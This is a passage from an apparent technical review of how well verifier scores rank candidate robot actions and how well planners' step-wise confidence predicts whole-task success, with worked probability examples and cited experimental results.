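Most of this evidence is about task success, and direct tests of the scores are much less common. A direct test of ranking would start the robot from the same state many times, try each candidate action and let the robot's usual policy finish the task. The success rate after each action would show which one was best. This is practical in a simulator, which can restore an earlier state exactly. On a real robot it would take a lot of time, since even 100 runs per action leave a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

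An easier check is to choose at random among the samples. In Hsieh and colleagues' simulation, random choice succeeded 77.5% of the time, slightly less often than taking a single sample. Park and colleagues found that random choice raised success by only about one point in a simulated kitchen, while DiVeR raised it by 6 points for one robot model and 12 for another. The verifiers' scores must therefore contain some information about which movement is better.

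Higher task success does not show how accurate the ranking is, because the gain also depends on how much the candidate actions differ in their success rates. Suppose a verifier picks the better of two actions 75% of the time. If the actions succeed 70% and 10% of the time, using the verifier gives a 55% success rate, against 40% for random choice. If they succeed 80% and 78% of the time, the same verifier improves on random choice by only half a percentage point.

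In tests of the failure detector SAFE, an action model's token probabilities predicted success poorly, but those tests compared whole attempts rather than actions from the same state.

A planner's confidence scores can be calibrated at each step without showing how often the whole task will succeed. Suppose a planner is 80% confident at each of two steps and is right 80% of the time at each. It gets both steps right 64% of the time if the errors are independent, 80% if the two errors always happen in the same runs, and 60% if they never happen in the same run.

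Lin and colleagues measured this kind of calibration in software agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict final success better than the current step number alone. Combining the results from all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. The agents were not controlling robots, but a robot planner that takes many dependent steps could have the same problem.
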